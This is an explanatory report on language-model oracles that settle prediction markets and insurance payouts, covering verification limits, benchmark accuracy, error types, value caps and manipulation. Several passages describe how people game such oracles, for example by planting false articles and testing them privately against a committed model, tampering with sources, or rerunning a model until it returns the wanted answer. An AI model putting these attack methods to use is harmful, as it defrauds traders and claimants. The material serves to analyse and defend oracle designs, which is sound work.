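# Safeguards for oracles that rely on a language model: value limits, redundancy, abstention and human dispute windows

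## What is a model-based oracle, and what happens when it is wrong?

A model-based oracle feeds a language model's answer to a factual question into an automated decision, usually a payment. The question might be whether a flight landed late, a company sold an asset or two governments signed a treaty. The best-documented examples serve prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. Companies that build these oracles propose the same design for insurance claims.

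A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together, and a smart contract is a program on that ledger that moves money automatically when its conditions are met. The program can read only what is already on the ledger, so an outside system, which blockchain engineers call an oracle, has to write facts such as a football score or a court ruling onto the chain. Caldarelli (2025), in *Can Artificial Intelligence solve the blockchain oracle problem?*, describes the resulting "oracle problem" as a contradiction. People build blockchains so that nobody has to trust an intermediary, but they have to trust one again when a contract depends on an outside fact. In his example, two parties can swap currencies through a bug-free contract without trusting each other, but somebody still has to supply the exchange rate.

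Ordinary oracles handle exchange rates and scores reasonably well. Several servers each fetch the figure independently, and a program discards the outliers and combines the rest. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey from the academic Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3), points out that most such oracles handle only clean, structured data. The insurer AXA could automate its flight-delay policy, Fizzy (since discontinued), because a delay is a simple event that the parties can define in advance. A claim for a damaged car rests on a police report, the claimant's own account and a repair shop's inspection, which no data feed carries. Prediction markets also face questions that no feed can answer. For these, Polymarket, a large blockchain-based market, relies on some people to submit answers and others to settle disagreements. The main appeal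 of a language model here is that it can read rules and news in ordinary language faster and more cheaply than people can.

### Resolution is not forecasting

Resolution is the official decision on what happened, and it determines who gets the money. Forecasting is estimating what will happen. A market's price is a forecast, so a price of 70 cents is not necessarily a mistake if the event fails to occur, whereas a resolution is either right or wrong. Resolving a question also differs from forecasting because the model has to find and read evidence that already exists.

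Forecasting and resolution do get mixed up in practice. Truth Bot is an experimental answering program from UMA, the service that resolves Polymarket's contracts. Allen and colleagues report that a good portion of its errors came from answers submitted before the deadline, when it was in effect forecasting instead of resolving. Bad resolution also damages the forecasts. *What to do when prediction markets fail*, an essay from a16z crypto, an investor in the field, points out that once traders distrust the resolver, the price reflects both the chance of the event and a guess about the ruling.

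### One question through the pipeline

In May 2026 Polymarket ran a contract worded "MicroStrategy sells any Bitcoin by May 31, 2026?" with a cut-off at 11:59 p.m. Eastern Time. According to Crypto Valley Journal's *Polymarket UMA dispute over Strategy's Bitcoin sale puts UMA to the test* (2026), the company, now named Strategy, sold 32 bitcoin for about $2.5 million between 26 and 31 May. It disclosed the sale in a regulatory filing on 1 June, after the cut-off. Trading volume on the contract exceeded $60 million. The market went through Polymarket's usual process, but a model-based oracle could fail on the same question.

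Problems start with the wording of the question and its rules, before any model runs. Traders on the Yes side pointed out that the filing put the sale before 4 p.m. on 31 May. Polymarket answered that no company statement, blockchain data or consensus of credible reporting had confirmed a sale within the market's timeframe. Both sides agreed on the facts but disagreed on whether the rules required the sale or its confirmation to fall within that timeframe, and even a perfect reading of the news could not have settled that. Wording has stalled larger markets too. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) reports a dispute over whether an interim agreement met the contract's requirement of a "permanent" peace.

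Chainlink's *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development*, a vendor's account of its own prototype, divides the model's work among three modules. The first rewrites the question with explicit dates and conditions, because Chainlink found that models handle relative time badly. For the Strategy contract, the wording chosen at this step would have decided the outcome. The answer to "Did Strategy sell any bitcoin before the cut-off?" is yes, but the answer to "Had anyone credible confirmed a sale before the cut-off?" is no.

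The second module retrieves sources by searching the web through a service such as Perplexity and downloading whole pages, so the model works from the full text rather than excerpts. The same search would have found no filing on the night of 31 May but would have found one two days later. The module can also retrieve a page that someone has tampered with. a16z crypto describes a contract on territorial control in Ukraine whose rules named an online map, which someone allegedly edited to influence the result.

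The third module reads the pages and produces an answer with a written trace of its reasoning. It is prone to the usual errors of language models, such as stating facts with no basis in the sources (hallucination), making arithmetic mistakes and putting events in the wrong order. Chainlink's prototype struggled with questions such as whether an interest-rate rise came before or after a report on economic output. The Strategy question is similar because it requires putting a sale, a deadline and a disclosure in order.

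A proposer, which may be a person or a program, then submits the answer to the chain with a bond, money the proposer loses if the answer is judged wrong. UMA runs an optimistic oracle, which accepts a proposed answer unless someone disputes it within a set period called the dispute window. Errors at this stage come from inattention, because a wrong answer that nobody challenges becomes the official one. In the Strategy market, challengers disputed two proposals of "No", and the question went to a vote of UMA token holders, who could choose "No", "Yes" or "Too Early".

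Payout is the last step, and it is irreversible. Until the contract accepts an answer as final, people can still correct a mistake, though this takes time and may require a bond. Afterwards the contract pays the holders of the winning side and has no procedure for taking the money back. *Credibly Neutral AI Oracles*, by Gensyn, a company developing its own oracle, describes the contract's action as automatic and irreversible, though one of the paper's own cases qualifies this. In 2019 a faulty data feed sent the wrong exchange rate for the Korean won to the trading protocol Synthetix, and traders exploited the error, but their trades were later reversed. Traders would be unwise to count on a reversal. Polymarket's terms of use disclaim responsibility for disputes over resolution, according to *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes*, a Wall Street Journal investigation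 carried by Mint.

### What a proof can prove

Vendors often describe oracle answers as verified or proven. Chainlink's *The Mechanics of a Prediction Market Oracle*, for instance, refers to a "definitive answer" and, within two sentences, to a "cryptographic proof" that the contract consumes. Such language can refer to three different claims: that the data came from the named source, that the named model ran on that data, and that the answer is true.

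Proving where data came from is hard because the encryption that protects ordinary web traffic uses a key that the reader shares with the website. A dishonest reader could use that key to forge a page, and a third party could not tell. Allen and colleagues describe two remedies. Town Crier fetches the page inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor that issues a signed statement of what it did. DECO splits the key between the user and the oracle, so that the user cannot forge the page. Either method can establish that a weather report came from a given site, but not that the report is correct.

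To show that a particular model ran, an operator can again use trusted hardware, or attach a zero-knowledge proof, a short mathematical proof that lets others check a computation without repeating it. These proofs are currently far too slow. Allen and colleagues cite proving times of around a minute for networks of about 18 million parameters, which is several orders of magnitude from practical use with frontier language models. Trusted hardware adds less than 7% to the running cost, but users have to trust the manufacturer and anyone with physical access to the machine. A flaw known as the ÆPIC Leak has also allowed attackers to forge the hardware's signed statements using software alone.

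Evidence of which model and prompt were run is still useful, because without it an operator could swap in a cheaper model or change the prompt after seeing the bets. Gensyn proposes fixing the model's weights and the prompt before a market opens, so that nobody's position can influence the answer. The company acknowledges that this guarantees little on its own, since an object with no ability to judge the question would be just as independent of the bets.

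An answer can pass both checks and still be false. Gensyn reports that in April 2026 a market on the temperature in Paris settled on the reading of one airport sensor, although no other weather source in the city matched it. A trader made more than $21,000 from the reading, and the authorities are investigating whether someone heated the sensor, perhaps with a hairdryer. The data did come from the named source, and a model run honestly would have copied the number correctly.

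An oracle's answer can be correct under a contract's rules even when it doesn't match what happened. a16z crypto describes a case from November 2025, in which a contract on when the US government shutdown would end named the Office of Personnel Management's website as its source. President Trump signed the funding bill on 12 November, but the website did not change until the 13th. Traders who had correctly predicted the 12th lost, as the rules required.

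Chaos Labs' *Edge Proofs*, which announced an oracle for the 2024 US presidential election, acknowledges that such oracles "do not act as arbiters of truth". It also calls machine-learning models "fully verifiable", which is true at most of their computation. It gives the example of the 2024 Venezuelan election, where Polymarket's rules referred both to official information and to a consensus of credible reporting. Chaos Labs writes that the global consensus favoured Nicolás Maduro, while a16z crypto takes the consensus of credible reporting to have favoured the opposition. Proving where the data came from or that the model ran correctly would not show which account is right.

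### Two views of oracle error

Caldarelli answers the question in his title with "clearly no, but it can help mitigate it". One reason he gives is that a model that reads a false article will repeat the falsehood in a more polished form. He also doubts that models can reliably check one another, because they share weaknesses and perhaps training data, and may settle on the same made-up answer where evidence is missing. In addition, the computers that maintain a blockchain must all reach identical results, while a language model can give different outputs to the same query. Operators can reduce the randomness, but this lowers quality somewhat. He concludes that AI "does not remove the need for trust; it redistributes it", and he recommends combining models with financial incentives, cryptographic proofs and human governance.

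This is a position paper without new measurements, and its central argument proves a little less than its tone suggests. Neither a model nor a human proposer can certify that what they read is true, yet Polymarket has paid out based on answers from human proposers for years. The argument does show that a better model won't make trust unnecessary. It doesn't establish how often the model is wrong or what each mistake costs, and a designer needs to know both.

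In their survey, Allen and colleagues cite tests in which language models resolved Polymarket questions less accurately than people did, and conclude that any system built on such an oracle must handle errors in one of three ways. Designers can build the application to tolerate mistakes, for example by letting the model settle only markets with a small total payout, though this may be possible only in limited scenarios. They can have people check and arbitrate the model's answers, which slows decisions down. Or they can involve people only when the model declines to answer, which works if the model is good at recognising its own uncertainty. Allen and colleagues leave open whether models meet that condition. They also discuss running several models or agents to lower the error rate, but warn that naive versions can backfire because debate between agents may reduce accuracy.

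The survey's discussion assumes that nobody is attacking the system and treats manipulation as a separate problem. The three approaches are therefore advice about honest mistakes, and they don't cover cases like the Ukraine map or, if the suspicion is right, the Paris sensor.

### Where the four safeguards act

With a value limit, the designer decides in advance which questions the model may settle, usually by the amount of money at stake, and sends the rest to people. This caps how much a single error can cost but does not make the model more accurate.

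Redundancy applies while the system is producing the answer. Several models answer the same question, and a rule combines their outputs. This helps less when error correlation is high, meaning that different models tend to be wrong on the same questions. If they all fail together, the extra models add expense and their agreement creates false confidence.

An oracle can also abstain at this stage, meaning that it declines to answer a question. The question then normally escalates to human arbitration, where voters, jurors or staff decide. Two measures of how well abstention works are coverage, the share of questions the system answers without escalation, and selective accuracy, its accuracy on those questions. If an oracle receives 100 questions, answers 80 and gets 76 of those right, its coverage is 80% and its selective accuracy is 95%. Designers often base the decision to abstain on the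 model's stated confidence, which makes sense only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that answers it gives with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time.

The dispute window comes between the answer and the payout. Unlike the other three safeguards, it works only if an outsider notices the error, has a reason to object and can afford the bond.

A value limit would probably have kept a model from resolving a market as large as the Strategy contract. Several models might well have read the rules the same way and agreed on "No", and it is unclear whether any of them would have abstained. In this case, the dispute window stopped the two proposals of "No".

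## How often do model-based oracles get it wrong?

Researchers usually measure an oracle's accuracy by giving it questions that prediction markets have already settled and comparing its answers with the official resolutions. In an early test of this kind in 2025, Chainlink's prototype, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o, answered 1,660 Polymarket questions and matched the official result on 89.3% of them. It got about 178 wrong, each on a market where people had traded more than $100,000.

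The prototype got 99.7% of sports questions right, but 85.0% of those on cryptocurrency and 84.3% of those on politics. A football game ends at a known time and the league publishes the score. The prototype had more trouble with questions that required counting things over a period, such as "Did Elon Musk tweet about Dogecoin more than 3 times in March?" Chainlink points out that news articles rarely contain such counts because few readers want them.

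The 89.3% figure probably overstates how accurate a real oracle would be. Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, notes that Chainlink did not filter out events that might have been in GPT-4o's training data, so some answers could have come from that data. Chainlink also chose only heavily traded markets, which tend to concern heavily reported events. A model would have far less to read about an insurance claim for a burst pipe. Chainlink does not describe any limit on the dates of the pages its prototype could use, so the prototype may have used articles published well after a real oracle would have had to answer.

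### Accuracy depends on the question

Kota's own test, reported in a Yale thesis, controls the evidence more tightly. It uses 1,189 yes-or-no questions from Kalshi, a US-regulated prediction market, all from markets that closed on or after 1 May 2025, to limit what the models could remember. For each question, the search engine Exa retrieves up to ten sources published no later than one day after the resolution date. Three models receive the same sources and can't search for more. Each must answer Yes or No, with no option to abstain, and give a confidence score and its reasoning. Any difference in accuracy therefore comes from how the models interpret the sources.

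DeepSeek V3 scored 82.4%, an OpenAI model 82.3% and Meta's Llama 3.3 81.2%, so the best and worst were only 14 questions apart. It's unclear which OpenAI model Kota used, because the methods section lists GPT-5 nano but the results tables list GPT-4o.

Of the 1,189 questions, 59% resolved "No", so a program that always answered "No" would have scored 59%. The best model makes slightly fewer than half as many errors as that program would. The questions come from only 703 markets, so the effective sample is smaller than 1,189. A market such as "Which company will IPO in 2026?" has a separate question for each company. Counting each market once lowers the accuracy of the three models' combined vote only slightly, from about 83% to 82%.

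Accuracy varied much more between subjects than between models. The table shows Kota's results for the larger categories, in percent. The last column is for a combined vote that gives more weight to more confident models.

| Category | Number of questions | Best single model | Three models combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financials | 30 | 90.0 | 93.3 |
| Sports | 269 | 92.2 | 92.9 |
| Elections | 80 | 95.0 | 91.3 |
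| Entertainment | 230 | 87.8 | 87.8 |
| Politics | 311 | 76.2 | 79.4 |
| Crypto | 59 | 67.8 | 66.1 |
| Companies | 50 | 62.0 | 58.0 |

The single-model column slightly overstates performance because it uses the best model for each category, chosen after the results were known. Some categories are also small. The 58% for companies is based on only 50 questions and could easily be ten points too high or too low. Even so, an operator who read only the overall average would badly underestimate the risk of letting a model settle questions about companies.

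The crypto errors look partly avoidable. Many of these questions are about a price at a stated time, and a web search tends to return commentary, forecasts or prices from nearby days. Kota proposes sending such questions to an ordinary price feed, which would answer them directly. The models may also have seen too little of each page. Kota's published commands have Exa return excerpts of up to 2,000 characters, whereas Chainlink's prototype read whole pages and did much better on crypto. The two tests used different questions, so the comparison is only suggestive.

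Kota took the questions from KalshiBench, a benchmark that Nel (2025) built from 1,531 settled Kalshi markets in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*. Nel had five models each predict the outcomes of 300 markets that closed after 1 October 2025, and does not mention giving them web search. Claude Opus 4.5 was the most accurate at 69.3%, in a sample where always answering "No" would have scored 60%. Kota lists this as the best earlier result on the benchmark and warns that the retrieval differed. The tasks also differed, because Nel's models were predicting events while Kota's could read reports of what had happened.

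Nel also concludes that the models are badly overconfident, but the paper's figures conflict. In one table, GPT-5.2 is wrong on 27.7% of the predictions it made with more than 90% confidence, while in another it is right on only 33.7% of them. The prompt asked each model for its confidence that the answer was Yes. GPT-5.2 gave a figure below 50% only once in 300 questions, yet it was right 65% of the time in a sample where most answers were No, so it probably reported its confidence in whichever answer it chose. If so, 33.7% is the share of the questions it answered with more than 90% confidence that resolved "Yes", and GPT-5.2 was much less overconfident than Nel's headline result implies.

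### How models reach the wrong answer

Kota's thesis describes four types of error that a model can make on its own, plus a fifth that arises only when models debate. It gives an example of each of the first four but not how often they occurred. In all four examples, the market had resolved "Yes" and all three models answered "No".

The simplest type of error comes from missing evidence. One question asked whether the actor Glen Powell would host an episode of *Saturday Night Live* in its 51st season. The search returned ten sources listing confirmed hosts, but none mentioned him, because they either appeared before the announcement or left him out. The models cited his absence from several credible lists and wrongly answered "No", although their reasoning from those sources was sound.

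Kota's example of a dating error is a question about whether the S&P 500 would rise above 6,699.99 between 19 March 2025 and 1 January 2026. All ten sources were forecasts from 2023 and 2024. The models correctly reasoned that a forecast doesn't show that the index passed that level, but then concluded that it hadn't, even though their sources were too old to report it either way. The case could also count as missing evidence, since no source gave the index's actual value during the period.

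Models also invent criteria. The question in one contract was whether "Star" appeared on Taylor Swift's album *The Life of a Showgirl*, and the rules made clear that this meant the word in the lyrics. One model treated "Star" as a performer's name and answered "No" with 75% confidence. The other two interpreted the question correctly but reported that the word did not appear in their sources, although several of those sources covered the lyrics at length. Kota suggests that the models may not have fully processed those pages.

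In the last case, all three models were too cautious in the same way. The question was whether the first budget reconciliation bill to become law before 2027 would cut Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes, by at least $800 billion. The sources put the cuts in the House bill at about $625 billion and said the Senate bill would add more than $200 billion, for a total of roughly $825 billion. Each model found these figures but answered "No" because no source confirmed that a bill had become law. Kota treats this as a bias that the models share. That is a reasonable description, but the caution had some justification. Without confirmation that the bill had passed, the honest answer was "can't tell", which the test did not allow.

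### Why missing evidence looks like a confident "No"

The instructions in Kota's test help explain these mistakes. They tell the model to base its decision on "definitive evidence" and to prioritize outcomes that have already occurred. A single report can establish that something happened, but few sources report that Glen Powell did not host a show. A model that finds no report therefore tends to answer "No", whether the event never took place or the search missed it.

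The more likely a search is to find an event that happened, the more strongly an empty search suggests that the event didn't happen. Suppose that 41% of the events in a set of questions happened, as in Kota's sample, and that the search never returns a false report. If the search finds a share *r* of the events that happened, the chance that an event happened despite an empty search is 0.41(1 − *r*) / (0.41(1 − *r*) + 0.59). When the search finds 95% of real events, that chance is about 3%, and "No" is a sensible answer. When it finds only half, the chance is about 26%.

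The model can't easily distinguish these two situations. In both, it may be given ten relevant articles from respectable outlets, none of which mentions the event. It can quote them accurately and explain why they support "No", so its reasoning and confidence score may give no sign that the crucial article is missing.

A lack of news coverage is good evidence that a major event did not happen. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, give the example of a US attack on Greenland, which everyone would hear about. A lack of coverage means much less when the event is obscure. One of their questions asked whether the US Treasury would add at least five people or organisations linked to Venezuela to its sanctions list under certain orders. The models found no news of this and answered incorrectly. They would have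 had to query the sanctions database to check properly, and most current agents struggle with search forms, pages that load only after a click and long PDF documents.

This also matters for oracles outside prediction markets. Insurance claims usually concern events that no newspaper covers, so a model that treats missing reports as proof that nothing happened would reject valid claims more often than it would pay false ones.

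### What newer models can do

Chainlink's GPT-4o and at least two of Kota's three models date from 2024, so their error rates are probably higher than those of a system built today. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, provide a rare comparison of older and newer models on the same questions. They gave five models with web search 259 Polymarket questions that traders had disputed, ran each model three times and took its majority answer. DeepSeek V3.1, Qwen Max and Claude 4.5 Sonnet agreed with the final resolution 88% to 90% of the time, compared with 78% for GPT-4o. The newer models' answers also varied less between runs, which matters when a second run could send the money to the other side. Qwen Max received the top stability rating on 96% of the markets, compared with 64% for GPT-4o.

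These questions should be harder than average, since people had already argued about them. Wen and colleagues told the models to use only information from before the final decision, but only the prompt enforced this, so a model could have found a news story about the ruling and repeated it. That weakens the 90% figure more than the comparison between models, although a model that is better at searching would also be better at finding the ruling.

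Bosse and colleagues at FutureSearch, a forecasting company, ran the most recent test of a complete resolving system. They generated 1,499 questions about events in late 2025 and used three Gemini 3 Pro agents to search the live web for the answers in January 2026. When the three disagreed, a Claude Opus 4.5 agent gave an additional opinion. An expert forecaster then checked 100 randomly chosen questions by hand and found four errors. The system had picked the wrong side on two questions, and on the other two it had answered Yes or No when it should have voided the question because the required data didn't exist.

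Four errors in 100 would normally give a rate of 4%, but the paper reports 4.9% because it assumes, before seeing the data, that every error rate is equally likely. This has the same effect as adding one error and one correct answer to the sample, which gives 5/102. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6% to 9.8% (the 95% interval).

The questions were also unusually well suited to a machine. The company's software drafted 14,073 questions and discarded nearly nine in ten as unclear, hard to resolve automatically, poor in quality or duplicates. Real markets and insurance policies use whatever wording people wrote. Even on the filtered questions, the choice of model mattered. One question was whether the US transport department would list certain road-safety grants on its website during a set period. Gemini 3 Pro checked the current page, found a "last updated" date within the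 period and answered. Depending on the prompt, Opus 4.5 either determined that it couldn't verify the answer or found archived copies of the page from the right dates.

Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.5 came out in late 2025, and there seems to be no published test of a 2026 model as a resolver. AI forecasting has improved quickly since then. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that in September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament with hundreds of entrants, for the first time. Months earlier, most of Nel's models had barely beaten always answering "No". Forecasting is a different task from resolution, but both require searching widely and reading carefully, so resolution has probably improved too.

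For clearly worded questions about well-reported events, 5% is therefore a better guess at today's error rate than Kota's 18%, and the true figure may be lower. A current agent could search again for Glen Powell instead of relying on ten fixed sources, but it couldn't find unpublished facts. There is also little evidence on how newer models handle the company and crypto questions where Kota's models did worst.

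Even 5% is high for a payment system. UMA's *managed proposers* reports that about 1.3% of UMA's proposals are disputed. The dispute rate can differ from the error rate, because people sometimes dispute correct answers and miss wrong ones. But if a model answered the same questions with a 5% error rate and people disputed every mistake, UMA would have to handle nearly four times as many disputes.

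Gensyn recommends auditing a model on resolved historical questions to learn where its errors cluster, but its proposal gives no measured error rate. Live markets already depend on such models. The Block's *a16z crypto-backed Gensyn launches Delphi, an AI-settled information markets platform* describes a Gensyn service where AI settles user-created markets on niche subjects. A search that finds nothing is least informative on such subjects.

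### The answer key can be wrong

Except for the hand check by Bosse and colleagues, all these resolution tests count an answer as correct when it matches the market's official resolution. Nel argues that Kalshi's legally binding criteria make outcomes unambiguous, but *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026), a study of AI trading, found an ambiguous Kalshi contract. The contract, titled "What will be the top AI model this month?", would pay out if a particular Claude model was "top-ranked" on 30 April 2026. The rule didn't name a ranking, and several plausible ones exist. Kalshi's resolution would depend on which leaderboard its staff consulted, and a model that chose another would count as wrong.

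At Kalshi, a staff member decides whether events meet the criteria. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* quotes the rules of a market on whether Iran's leader Ali Khamenei would be "out of power". The rules cover his being prevented from fulfilling his duties, and *Mantic Monday* asks whether getting stuck in an elevator and missing a key meeting would count. With thousands of markets resolving each month, some will depend on details like this. In those cases, the recorded answer is one person's reasonable judgement, and another person might have judged differently.

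Some Polymarket resolutions are harder to defend. Gensyn describes a market on whether Ukraine would sign a minerals deal with the United States before April 2025, which a holder of more than a quarter of UMA's voting tokens pushed to "Yes" without evidence of a deal. CryptoSlate's *Polymarket faces major credibility crisis after whales forced a “YES” UFO vote* reports that a $16 million market on the release of government UFO files also resolved "Yes", although the government had released no documents. A test that scores oracles against the official results would count a correct "No" on either market as an error.

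Mistakes in the official resolutions used to grade oracles matter more as models improve. If 2% of resolutions were wrong, a perfect oracle would score 98%. An oracle that was right 95% of the time would score about 93% if its errors were independent of the market's, and more than a quarter of its apparent mistakes would really be the market's. Wrong resolutions can also inflate a model's score if it finds and copies them.

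Recorded closing dates cause a further problem. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* excludes Kalshi events whose listed closing time fell more than an hour after the outcome was settled. Kota and Nel both use closing dates to remove questions that a model might remember from training. A question about an event that happened months before its market closed could pass that filter even though the answer was already in the training data.

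Some questions may have no factual answer to test a model against. Polymarket asked whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July 2025, and the market drew more than $200 million in trades. Wen and colleagues report that he wore a dark jacket, shirt and trousers to a NATO summit, and that some traders called the outfit a suit while others disagreed because it lacked a tie or a matching set. UMA's voters settled on "No". On such a question, a model's accuracy is its agreement with whoever has the authority to decide.

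An independent check like the one Bosse and colleagues commissioned avoids copying a market's mistakes, but it depends on one expert's judgement and is slow. The expert took an average of 13 minutes per question, even with AI assistance. At that pace, checking all of Kota's questions would take about 258 hours.

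## Which decisions are small enough to leave to the model?

People can't check every answer at 13 minutes each, so a designer has to decide which answers are worth the time. One way is to set a value limit, which leaves an answer to the model only if the money at stake is under a cap. If the model is wrong with probability *p* and a wrong answer sends *V* dollars to the wrong side, the expected loss is *pV*, so capping *V* limits it.

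The cap depends on how much a human decision costs. If a person costs *c* dollars per decision and is wrong with probability *h*, and the model is wrong with probability *p*, using the person is worthwhile when the value at stake, *V*, is greater than *c* / (*p* − *h*). With a model that is wrong 5% of the time and a person who is wrong 1% of the time, 13 minutes of human work at $60 an hour costs $13, so the break-even point is $13 / 0.04, or $325. If the question needs a $1,000 formal arbitration, the break-even point rises to $25,000, and if the model's error rate also falls to 3%, it rises to $50,000. The wage, arbitration cost and human error rate are made up, but the example shows that a cheap human check can justify a very low cap.

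*V* should be the open interest, meaning the money the contract holds for its traders. Trading volume is easier to find but counts the same dollar every time it changes hands, so it can greatly overstate what a wrong answer would cost.

Value caps look attractive because most of the money is in a few markets. *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch* (Mahrous, 2026) examined 802,863 settled Polymarket contracts created between January 2023 and May 2026. The median contract had $3,542 in lifetime trading, while the top tenth accounted for 88.6% of all trading. A cap that excluded only that top tenth would leave the model nine contracts in ten but about 11% of the volume. Many of the contracts are 15-minute bets on cryptocurrency prices, which a price feed can settle without a language model. A cap also doesn't lower the model's error rate, and a model that is wrong 5% of the time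 would still pay the wrong side 5,000 times if it settled 100,000 small contracts.

### Small losses can arrive together

Suppose a model settles 1,000 contracts worth $1,000 each and is wrong 5% of the time. The expected loss is $50,000. If the errors are independent, the total has a standard deviation of about $6,900, and an operator who promised to compensate traders could set aside $70,000 and almost always have enough. If all 1,000 contracts instead depend on one web page that the model has a 5% chance of misreading, the expected loss is still $50,000, but the operator will lose either nothing or $1 million. Even a correlation of 0.1 between errors on different contracts raises the standard deviation tenfold, to about $69,000.

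Kota's results suggest that errors on related contracts cluster. In his data, 486 markets contained more than one question, and the totals imply exactly two each. The three models' combined vote got about 15% of these questions wrong. Both answers were wrong in 8% of markets, compared with about 2% if errors within a market were unrelated. The correlation is about 0.46, though some of it probably arises because certain subjects are harder than others. In another 14% of markets, the vote got one answer right and the other wrong. Kota warns that traders could exploit such inconsistencies.

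A cap on each contract is too loose when many contracts concern the same event. The largest event in Mahrous's sample had 144 contracts, so a $10,000 cap on each would allow $1.44 million to depend on one set of facts. A designer can add a second cap for the whole event, and a third for all contracts that rely on the same source.

### Manipulators can add up small gains

Someone who wants to manipulate an oracle also cares about the total profit across many markets. In *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Dai, Jia and Yu (2026) studied Polymarket contracts that pay $1 if the price of bitcoin rises over a five-minute window. A trader can buy such a contract and then trade bitcoin in the last few seconds to push the price above where it started. The researchers identified about 1,600 windows with unusually heavy trading just before the close. None of these windows would have stood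 out as a major market, but 821 accounts together made $8.2 million in them over two months, or about $5,100 per window.

Dai and colleagues identified the manipulators by their profits, so they may have counted some traders who were merely lucky. The results of the bets are harder to explain by luck. A side that the market gave at least a 90% chance just before the close lost 1% of the time in ordinary windows, but 34% of the time when the late trading went against it. In August 2026 Polymarket switched from the price at a single instant to a 60-second average, and the pattern largely disappeared.

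These contracts settle on a price feed, so the study shows how manipulators behave rather than how a language model fails. Polymarket's remedy was to make the answer more expensive to influence, without changing the size of the contracts. A model-based oracle could still do something similar by requiring several independent sources instead of one page read at one moment.

The suspected tampering with the Paris temperature sensor fits the same pattern, because it seems to have happened twice. *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, 2026) reports that the sensor jumped to 22°C on 6 April and again on 15 April, and that traders won $14,000 and $20,000 on the two readings. El País' *Una subida de temperatura de hasta 35.000 dólares* (2026) adds that the sensor stands beside a road where anyone can reach it. If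 someone did heat it with a hairdryer, the attack cost almost nothing and would still have been profitable under a low cap.

*Augur* (2015), the design paper for an early blockchain prediction market, states the general condition that an attack doesn't pay if the most an attacker could gain is less than the least the attack would cost. The possible gain is the money in all of Augur's unsettled contracts plus the money in "parasitic" contracts, which other people write elsewhere and settle by copying Augur's answer. Augur's last resort is a contest in which holders commit their tokens to one answer. To win, an attacker must commit more tokens to the false answer than honest holders commit to the true one. The paper assumes that honest holders commit at least a fifth of all tokens, that tokens committed to a false answer become worthless, and that parasitic contracts add at most 50% to the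 money in Augur's own contracts. For an attack not to pay, all the tokens together must then be worth at least 1.5 / 0.2 = 7.5 times the money in Augur's own contracts.

That "half again" is a guess, and the paper says nobody can know the true amount. A capped oracle has the same problem, because its answer to a $5,000 contract could also decide a $5 million bet on another platform, and its operator might never hear of it. The cost of attacking a model-based oracle is mainly the cost of planting false evidence, and there seems to be no published estimate of that.

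### Stakes can grow after launch

A designer who writes the rules doesn't know how much money the contract will attract. The question of whether President Zelenskyy would wear a suit drew more than $200 million in trading. Mahrous tried to predict from a contract's text and settings whether it would reach $1,000 in trading volume. On contracts from the same period as the training data, the predictor ranked a contract that reached $1,000 above one that didn't 94% of the time. When it was trained only on contracts created up to late 2025 and tested on later ones, this fell to 58%, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing.

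Polymarket had changed what it listed, and about 77% of the later contracts used a form of question that did not appear in the training data. New kinds of contract also tend to attract nearly four times as much trading as otherwise similar ones, so the forecasts are least reliable for the contracts that most need a cap. Retraining every quarter brought the figure back to 91%, but only after the new kinds of contract had entered the training data.

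The smart contract could instead enforce the cap by refusing deposits once the total reaches it. Traders might respond by opening an identical contract, so the limit would have to cover copies too. Alternatively, the oracle could check the amount at resolution and send contracts over the cap to people. Traders would then not know in advance who would judge their bet, and some could influence the choice. On Augur, anyone can deposit money and receive a full set of shares, one for each outcome, which together are worth the deposit whatever happens. On a market with a similar rule, a trader who expected the model to rule against them could deposit enough to push the contract over the cap, force a human decision, and get the money back minus fees.

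### Is it enough for the model to be predictable?

In January 2026, a16z crypto published *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*, an essay by Stanford political economist Andrew Hall. It proposes that whoever creates a contract should name the exact model version, the prompt and the sources, and record that choice on the blockchain. Traders could then check how the contract will be judged before deciding whether to bet. After the event, the model would run with that prompt, and its output would decide who gets paid. Hall suggests starting with lower-stakes contracts to build a track record. People would still choose which models to trust and decide what to do when one gives an obviously wrong answer. Hall works with a16z's research lab, and a16z crypto has a financial interest in AI settlement through Gensyn.

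Hall accepts that models make mistakes but argues that traders can allow for them: "The model doesn't have to be perfect; it has to be predictable." Suppose traders know that a model reports 80% of the events that happen and never reports one that doesn't. If an event has a 60% chance of happening, a share that pays $1 on "Yes" is worth 0.6 × 0.8 × $1 = $0.48. Someone who buys at that price breaks even on average, even though the model misses some events.

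This protects the trader but distorts the forecast, because the market now shows 48% for an event with a 60% chance. Hall complains of the same distortion when bad resolution causes it. A reader could correct the price by dividing it by 0.8, but only if that figure is reliable for that type of question. An overall average wouldn't work, because accuracy varies so much between subjects.

Fixing the model in advance has other drawbacks. A contract that runs for a year will end up with a year-old model, and Wen and colleagues' comparison of GPT-4o with newer models from other developers suggests how much less accurate an older model can be. If the model and prompt are public, a manipulator can also draft a false article, run the model on it in private, and revise the article until the answer changes.

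Committing to a model is even less useful if nobody can reproduce its run. Bankless' *The Missing Layer in AI-Resolved Prediction Markets* notes that the same model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Chips perform thousands of calculations at once and finish them in varying order, which can create tiny numerical differences that build up until the output changes. A trader who lost could run the committed model again and get the opposite answer. An operator could also run it many times in private and submit only the answer it wanted. If each run has a 10% chance of producing "Yes", ten runs have a 65% chance of producing it at least once.

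When Wen and colleagues ran the models three times on disputed markets, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's answers varied on 4% of the markets and DeepSeek V3.1's on 12%. The models searched the web afresh on each run, so different search results may explain part of the variation.

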